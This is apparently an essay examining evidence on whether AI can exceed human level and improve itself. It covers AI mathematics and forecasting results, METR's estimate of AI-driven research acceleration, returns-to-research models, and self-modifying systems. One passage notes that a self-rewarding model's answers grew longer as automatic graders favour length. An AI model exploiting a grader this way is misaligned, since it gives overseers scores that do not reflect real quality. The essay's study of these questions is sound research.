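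Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find it. Three polynomials in three variables, with terms up to the fifth degree, have 168 coefficients. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, the search would have to cover about 10^80 combinations.

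The Navier–Stokes problem needed a long proof instead of a single example. The question was whether a fluid flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's 10,000 agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

Live Science reported that the proof has been checked by computer. For this, every step must be written in a formal language so that a program can confirm that each one follows from earlier steps by permitted rules. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem, but they don't need to trust the system that found the proof. In November 2026, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that infinite speeds can arise even without an outside force. Tao described their proof in a post that month, and it too has a version that a computer can check.

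These results are strong evidence that mathematical ability in AI did not stop at the level of expert mathematicians. They are less useful for measuring how far AI has passed that level, because successes on famous problems get much more attention than failed attempts on others, and people did part of the work on the November proof. Chollet could reply that the systems succeeded through speed and knowledge, without learning more efficiently than people do. But an AI that gets its advantage from speed has still passed human level, and premise 2 does not require a better conversion ratio.

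### Forecasting in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to keep up with AI at forecasting. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) runs the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest in which beginners and experienced forecasters answer new questions about current events each week. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that in September an AI won the Cup for the first time. Another AI came second, according to *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, October 2026).

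De Neufville, who works with a company that builds these systems, compares such results to exhibition matches, since anyone can enter and the winner of a single season may have been lucky.

Metaculus separately compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero means the teams did equally well.

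| Season | Bots' score relative to professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals were still slightly ahead in the summer, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Even so, four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

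"Statistical tie" can suggest more precision than the data support. Wilson's figures imply a margin of error of about six points, so the bots could have been several points better or worse. Reliably detecting a two-point lead would take about 20 times as many questions. The improvement since spring is just as uncertain, so the scores don't show whether the bots are still catching up or have levelled off.

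The results of this comparison so far fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, since the bots have not meaningfully outperformed a trained team. But they also fit a bot team that will later overtake the professionals, because a score that rises from below human level to above it must match it at some point. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to their essay, disputes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people at traditional questions, which is a stronger claim than Wilson's data support.

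### Telling a limit from a passing stage

The central question of Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), a Croatian translation of an article from The Economist, is whether prediction has limits that neither people nor AI can pass. A tie between people and AI does not answer that question.

Forecasters often measure error by squaring the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that, given everything forecasters know, each event on a list has a 70% chance of happening. Someone who always says 70% will have an average error of 0.21, and nobody with the same information can do better. Someone who always says 60% will score 0.22. Chance accounts for nearly all the error, so a clear difference in skill barely affects the score.

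Suppose a third forecaster does more research and discovers that half of these events have a 90% chance and half have a 50% chance. That forecaster's average error is 0.17. The error of 0.21 looked irreducible only to people who lacked this extra information.

De Neufville says the bots can do as much research and analysis in half an hour as he could do in a week. For one question, a bot read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. He thinks human forecasters often use judgment because a full analysis would take too long. If so, at least some human error comes from lack of time rather than chance. He also lists faults that developers could probably fix, such as an inability to read some web pages, and concludes that the bots are not close to the limit of their performance.

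Forecasters could clearly reduce some of their errors. According to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. In September, OpenAI published a solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. One surprise is weak evidence that the forecasts were bad, since 5% events do happen. But Alexander says that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and they could learn to correct an error that keeps going in the same direction.

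Prediction markets could also provide evidence. Their prices combine many people's bets, so an AI that consistently beat them would be reducing an error that the crowd had not. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) writes that the founder of one forecasting company told him its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months. Alexander believes the claim, but founders whose AI lost money have less reason to mention it. A full record of every company's bets would be much more convincing.

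Several kinds of data would help to separate a limit from a passing stage:

- **More questions.** Thousands of questions would show whether the best bots have a small but real lead.
- **More effort on the same questions.** If newer models and longer research stopped improving the scores, and very different systems all levelled off at the same point, a limit would become more likely.
- **Worlds that can run again.** The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can replay a saved game many times to see how often each outcome occurs. A thousand replays would give the true chance to within about three percentage points, so they could measure how far people and AI each are from the best possible forecast.

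The last method comes closest to measuring irreducible error directly, although a game is simpler than world politics. Replays can also test conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen if someone took a particular action. Alexander reports that AI did significantly worse on these about a year earlier, and that the experts he spoke to still rated it below the best human forecasters.

Narayanan and Kapoor would also need to say what counts as "meaningfully" outperforming people. They acknowledge that it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as stating probabilities that are too high or too low. Purely human teams are also becoming harder to find for comparison, because top forecasters already use AI for research.

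### Why some skills leave more room than others

A computer can check results in chess and mathematics. A chess program gets the result at the end of each game, and a proof checker can reject a faulty step immediately. Clifford Sosin, whom Smith quotes, argues that AI does well at coding, mathematics and most administrative work partly because people can verify the answers. A forecaster may wait months for a result and then learn little from it, because an unlikely outcome can follow a good forecast.

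Machines can also get far more practice than people in some fields. DeepMind's AlphaZero, a later version of AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess, played 44 million chess games against itself. A person who played ten games a day for 40 years would play 146,000. AlphaZero learned far less from each game than a person does but became much stronger than any person, so a bound on learning efficiency does little to limit a machine that can practice this much. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AlphaZero's few hours of training with self-driving cars, which took over two decades to develop because mistakes on real roads are dangerous.

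Chance and hidden information make forecasting harder, but they don't by themselves keep machines at human level. StarCraft players can't see most of what their opponents are doing. Poker has both hidden cards and luck, yet in 2017 the program Libratus clearly beat four leading professionals at a two-player form of the game. The match lasted 120,000 hands, which was enough to distinguish skill from luck, whereas forecasting tournaments have far fewer questions.

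In slides for a talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes between computational limits, intrinsic limits and limits of knowledge, and argues that most tasks are not like chess. Chess is mainly a problem of computation, because the whole position is visible and the rules are fixed. More computing cannot remove chance or supply a fact nobody has discovered. In chaotic systems such as the weather, better measurements also help only a little. If errors double every day, measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more precisely extends useful forecasts by only about ten days.

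Unlike chance, gaps in knowledge need not be permanent. A machine that can't deduce a missing fact may be able to run an experiment or find the fact in records that nobody has had time to read. Human performance on a task limited by missing knowledge reflects what people have found out so far, which may be less than what could be found out.

### Playing well and designing a better player

People improved these programs, which did not get better at designing programs as they got better at their own tasks. The strongest chess programs cannot write a chess program, and AlphaFold cannot invent a better way of predicting protein shapes.

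AlphaZero came closer to self-improvement. As its play improved, it produced better games to learn from, which helped it improve further. It overtook the leading chess program of the time after about four hours, and its gains had become small by the end of its nine-hour training run. Caplan expects self-reinforcing processes to level off, and this one did, but far above human level, which supports premise 2 on a small scale. However, AlphaZero improved its play but not its own learning method, which DeepMind's researchers had written.

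The language models that solve open problems in mathematics can also write software, so they could in principle work on their successors. Some of that work resembles mathematics, because a computer can quickly check whether a new program gives the same answer in less time. Other parts are more like forecasting, because researchers have to judge which idea from a small experiment will still work in a much larger model, and the only sure test may be a very expensive training run that takes months. An AI could be far better than people at the first kind of work but only match them at the second, which could then limit how quickly it produces a better successor.

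## Measurements of self-improvement inside AI companies

AI systems already help build their successors, and the companies that run them have begun to publish figures about this work. These figures test premise 5, that a self-improving system can remove the faults that limit it. Most of the underlying data come from the companies, which decide what to release.

### How much research AI does without help

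In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that people can give clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

OpenAI's November report of the same name estimates how often the company's agents finish a research task without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) breaks down the results by how long each task would take a person.

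| Time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The odds of success roughly tripled in both groups in seven months. But agents that can do some tasks lasting several days still failed at about two thirds of those that take one working day. Success also depended on the kind of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

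Researchers choose which tasks to give agents, and this affects the rates. The rates understate progress if researchers give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, and overstate it if researchers learn which tasks agents do well and give them only those.

The AI help is also expensive. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day.

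Anthropic reports that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, though it says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) calculated that if each line of code were as good and as concise as before, a researcher's total output would have more than doubled under every standard economic model he tried. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

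People who use AI tools report smaller gains in the value of their work than in its speed. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast, while median estimates of the gain in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR suspects that even these figures may be too high.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Faster coding matters for recursive self-improvement only if it leads to better models sooner. METR tried to measure this inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

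The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. METR found that scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other defensible analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this might be because Anthropic had understated the scores of its earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

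METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If progress became 1.9 times as fast, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI's help, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other AI developers. METR took no payment, but it depends on companies for access and acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

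In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that account. The difference matters for company policy, which uses a factor of 2 as a threshold, but it is far smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement.

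METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic's systems were therefore speeding up a process that people still ran. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### How much speed is lost between researchers and models

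Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if overall progress has doubled in speed, researchers must have sped up by much more. Progress in effective compute comes from better software and more training compute. If each had contributed half and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed.

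Better software in turn needs both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, and computing for experiments grows no faster than before, researchers must work nine times as fast to make software improve three times as fast. Cotra estimates four to nine times for this step. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra's final guess is about ten times. That is close to the twelve times that Anthropic's staff informally estimated, though such self-reports are weak confirmation.

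By the same calculation, making researchers ten times faster only doubles the speed of progress, so much of the gain is lost. Nathan Lambert, who studies language models, calls the process "lossy self-improvement" because friction reduces each gain before it reaches the next model. The process can still accelerate, but only if each new model speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of the work slows it down.

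In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outside estimates of its training compute have typically been too high. In the first step of the calculation, if software had contributed 80% of past progress instead of half, it would need to improve only 2.25 times as fast to double the total rate of progress. By the same reasoning as before, researchers would need to be about five times faster, not nine.

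The computing used for experiments may also explain some of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is a different quantity. In a reply to METR, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became faster would want to give them more computing for experiments. He uses a model by Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

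(research labour)^0.55 × (computing for research)^0.45

For example, suppose that research labour and computing for research both triple, making software progress three times as fast. Tripling labour alone would make it only 1.8 times as fast, so labour would account for about 40% of the increase. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration is below half, not 80%.

Both figures could be right for different questions. If Anthropic bought more computing because AI had made its researchers faster, then AI also indirectly caused the part of the acceleration that came from the extra computing. But a system improving itself on a fixed stock of chips couldn't speed up that way.

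### Estimating the returns to research

The returns to research, r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of cumulative effort over the same period. If effort has grown exponentially for long enough, cumulative effort grows at the same rate as yearly effort, so researchers can use the growth rate of headcount instead.

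*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that each year AI software has become about 2.5 times as efficient, while research staff have increased about 2.4-fold. That is 1.33 doublings of efficiency for every 1.24 doublings of staff, a ratio (r) of 1.07.

The efficiency figure pools four estimates that disagree widely. Each one would give a different value of r on its own.

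| What researchers measured | Gain per year | Value of r |
|---|---|---|
| Price of reaching a fixed score on science questions, adjusted for cheaper hardware | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Computing needed to train a language model to a fixed level | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Computing needed to train an image classifier to a fixed level | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Training improvements that help equally at every scale | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

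The lowest estimate comes from a study that retrained older language models with and without particular innovations. It accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of about 2,700 came from changes that help more as models use more computing, and only the remaining factor of about 2.6 was independent of scale. If that is right, much of what looks like software progress depended on growth in computing and would be harder to repeat with a fixed number of chips.

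Epoch AI adds that most software progress might come from better training data rather than better algorithms. It also warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change estimates of software progress by almost a factor of ten.

Values for other fields are similar. Tadepalli cites 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. Progress accelerates when the value is above 1, and only the range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above that threshold.

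Headcount also leaves out the growth in computing used for experiments. If that computing grew faster than the staff, total research inputs grew faster than headcount, and the true r is lower than the estimate based on headcount.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

The usual equation for r treats researchers as interchangeable, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli's counterexample is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford.

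Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many necessary tasks. AI can improve in capability, which he defines as the share of the tasks it can do, or in efficiency, its output per unit of computing on those tasks. With fixed computing and a fixed human staff, progress accelerates indefinitely only if both improve fast enough.

Efficiency alone fails because people become the bottleneck. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and L is the amount of human labour, even unlimited AI labour can't raise total research above

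L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. At Tadepalli's value of 0.61, if AI can do half the tasks, research can become at most about six times as productive as when people work alone, however cheap the AI becomes. If it can do 90% of them, the limit is about 370 times.

Making AI more capable is not enough to increase research greatly, because a fixed supply of AI labour has to cover more tasks. If the available chips can do only as much work as the human staff, total research can at most double, even if AI can do every task.

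Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons. The time horizon of the best models has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. He estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

This gives a capability return of 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), which means that the limit set by human labour rises about 11-fold when cumulative research doubles. The efficiency return is the r of 1.07 (interval 0.45 to 2.52). Each return has to exceed 1. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, varying the uncertain inputs.

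| Returns above 1 | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both, so progress keeps accelerating | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

Tadepalli cautions that the 49% figure depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. His finding that efficiency is the likelier bottleneck is more robust, since efficiency had the lower of the two returns in 80% of simulations. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined.

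Even if both conditions hold, the acceleration could be mild, because in the long run it depends on the lower return. With a return of 1.07, doubling cumulative research would raise the growth rate of AI technology by only about 5%.

The model ignores the computing needed for experiments, which might slow progress. It could also err in the other direction, because it counts AI that surpasses the best human researchers at a task only as more efficient, and so can't represent an explosion driven by superhuman judgment about what to study.

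### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested whether AI companies can replace experiments with more thought. They collected 27 observations of wages, headcount and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year.

They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which companies increase their research computing per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. If it is above 1, researchers and computing are substitutes, so plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, the two are complements, and a shortage of computing eventually stops extra researchers from helping.

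The first version of the model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would make researchers and computing good substitutes. Computing had become much cheaper relative to staff, and companies had responded by using far more of it per employee.

The other version counted experiments close to the size of the largest current models. These became more expensive even as computing became cheaper. For example, if the price of computing halves while the largest models need ten times as much of it, a full-size experiment costs five times as much. Companies did not respond to the higher price by replacing experiments with staff, and the estimate was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in this model, but the result was statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra thinking without extra experiments produces no additional progress.

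Whitfill and Wu don't know which version is right. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments the same every year, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

If researchers and experiments are complements, a software-only explosion would require new ideas to become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because progress would then explode even with only human researchers.

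Companies can reduce the need for full-size experiments by running small ones and extrapolating. If results from experiments a thousandth of the size hold at full size, a company can run 1,000 times as many with the same computing power. A constant advantage like this would not remove the bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's model, but an advantage that kept growing as AI improved might.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested AI's judgment in choosing experiments. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, models designed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the models drew conclusions. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the results with the best attempt at each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as those attempts, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

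This is direct evidence that better thinking can replace some experiments and that AI can do a central part of research better than experts. But eight tasks are too few to represent all AI research, and success on them may not carry over to decisions about the largest training runs.

### Curve fits and the choice of axis

Another way to look for a self-reinforcing process is to fit curves to past progress. Epoch AI compared several curves on four measures of AI ability by testing how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the measures showed that progress had sped up since 2023: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks.

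Across those three, two straight lines fit best, the second steeper than the first. The change seems to have come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Two straight lines suggest a single increase in speed, whereas a strong feedback loop should make the slope keep rising.

In September 2026, Naam reached a sceptical conclusion from his own curve fits, consistent with his view that the feedback is too weak to sustain itself. The main objection to his fits is that a straight line on a logarithmic axis is exponential growth, so a graph that seems to show no explosion can still show an ability that doubles every few months. Conversely, a curve that bends upwards on an ordinary axis may show only steady exponential growth. Researchers therefore have to say which quantity should accelerate before a fit can count for or against a feedback loop.

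Epoch AI's measures avoid part of this problem, because a steepening line on a plot of the logarithm of the time horizon means growth has become faster than exponential. But a recent bend is hard to interpret, because the few months of data after it can fit either a one-time increase in the growth rate or the start of a continuing increase.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

Company records mix the effects of AI with those of hiring and spending. Laboratory experiments can isolate self-improvement by letting a system modify itself while everything else stays the same. Some of the best-known experiments used models that are now old.

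In 2023 Zelikman and colleagues tested the Self-Taught Optimizer, a short program that uses a language model to improve other programs, including itself. Average performance improved over successive rounds with GPT-4 but got worse with the weaker GPT-3.5. A self-improvement loop can therefore stall at the start if the system is not good enough to judge its own changes.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, rewrites the code around a language model without changing the model. It keeps many earlier versions, so a change that looks unhelpful at first can still lead to a better design. Over 80 rounds, its score on a test of real programming problems rose from 20% to 50%. It did better than a comparison system that did not use its improved versions to make further changes, which makes it a small example of a system becoming better at improving itself.

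Training can also form a loop. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues had a model grade its own answers and then trained it to prefer the better ones. After three successive rounds, its answers won 9.9%, 15.4% and 20.4% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo's. The win rate rose almost as much in the third round as in the second, but the model's answers had also become longer, and automatic graders tend to favour longer answers.

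None of these experiments ran long enough, or changed enough of the system, to show where a full loop would stop. Improvements to the training of large models have also been much smaller in percentage terms. Whitfill and Wu cite Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent whose discoveries cut a language model's training time by 1%. Even if every round cut the remaining time by another 1%, halving it would take 69 rounds.

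### What researchers expect

Surveys show no consensus among AI researchers on whether AI could greatly accelerate technological progress. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some about the argument that, once AI does nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. Roughly half of those asked thought the argument had at least an even chance of being broadly right. They answered before companies had measured any acceleration from AI.

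Specialists still disagree widely despite the newer evidence. Cotra calculates that simply extrapolating Anthropic's acceleration, with each gain speeding up the next, implies superintelligence within a year. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

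### Present speed and the final level

The company data suggest that AI is already speeding up AI research, and METR's best estimate is that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. The data are much weaker evidence of how far this can go, because Ord's argument about local measurements implies that we can't infer the growth rate at ten or a thousand times today's level of ability from the rate near today's level.

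METR notes that models are also approaching the maximum scores on Anthropic's benchmarks. When a test has no harder questions left, a system slightly better than people and one far better can get the same score, so scores may stop rising even if the systems are still improving.

Tadepalli's 49% says nothing about a ceiling either, because his equations, like the simple growth equation, don't contain one.

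TasteVal comes closer to testing premise 2, because it compares AI with the best human attempts at part of the work of building better AI. Its result is evidence against a barrier at expert level in that part of the work. It can't show how far above experts AI could go, because any fixed research task needs some minimum amount of computing for experiments. If efficiency keeps doubling every three months, it will rise 16-fold in a year, and Jaffe and Sherburn may soon need harder tasks to tell whether the models are still improving.
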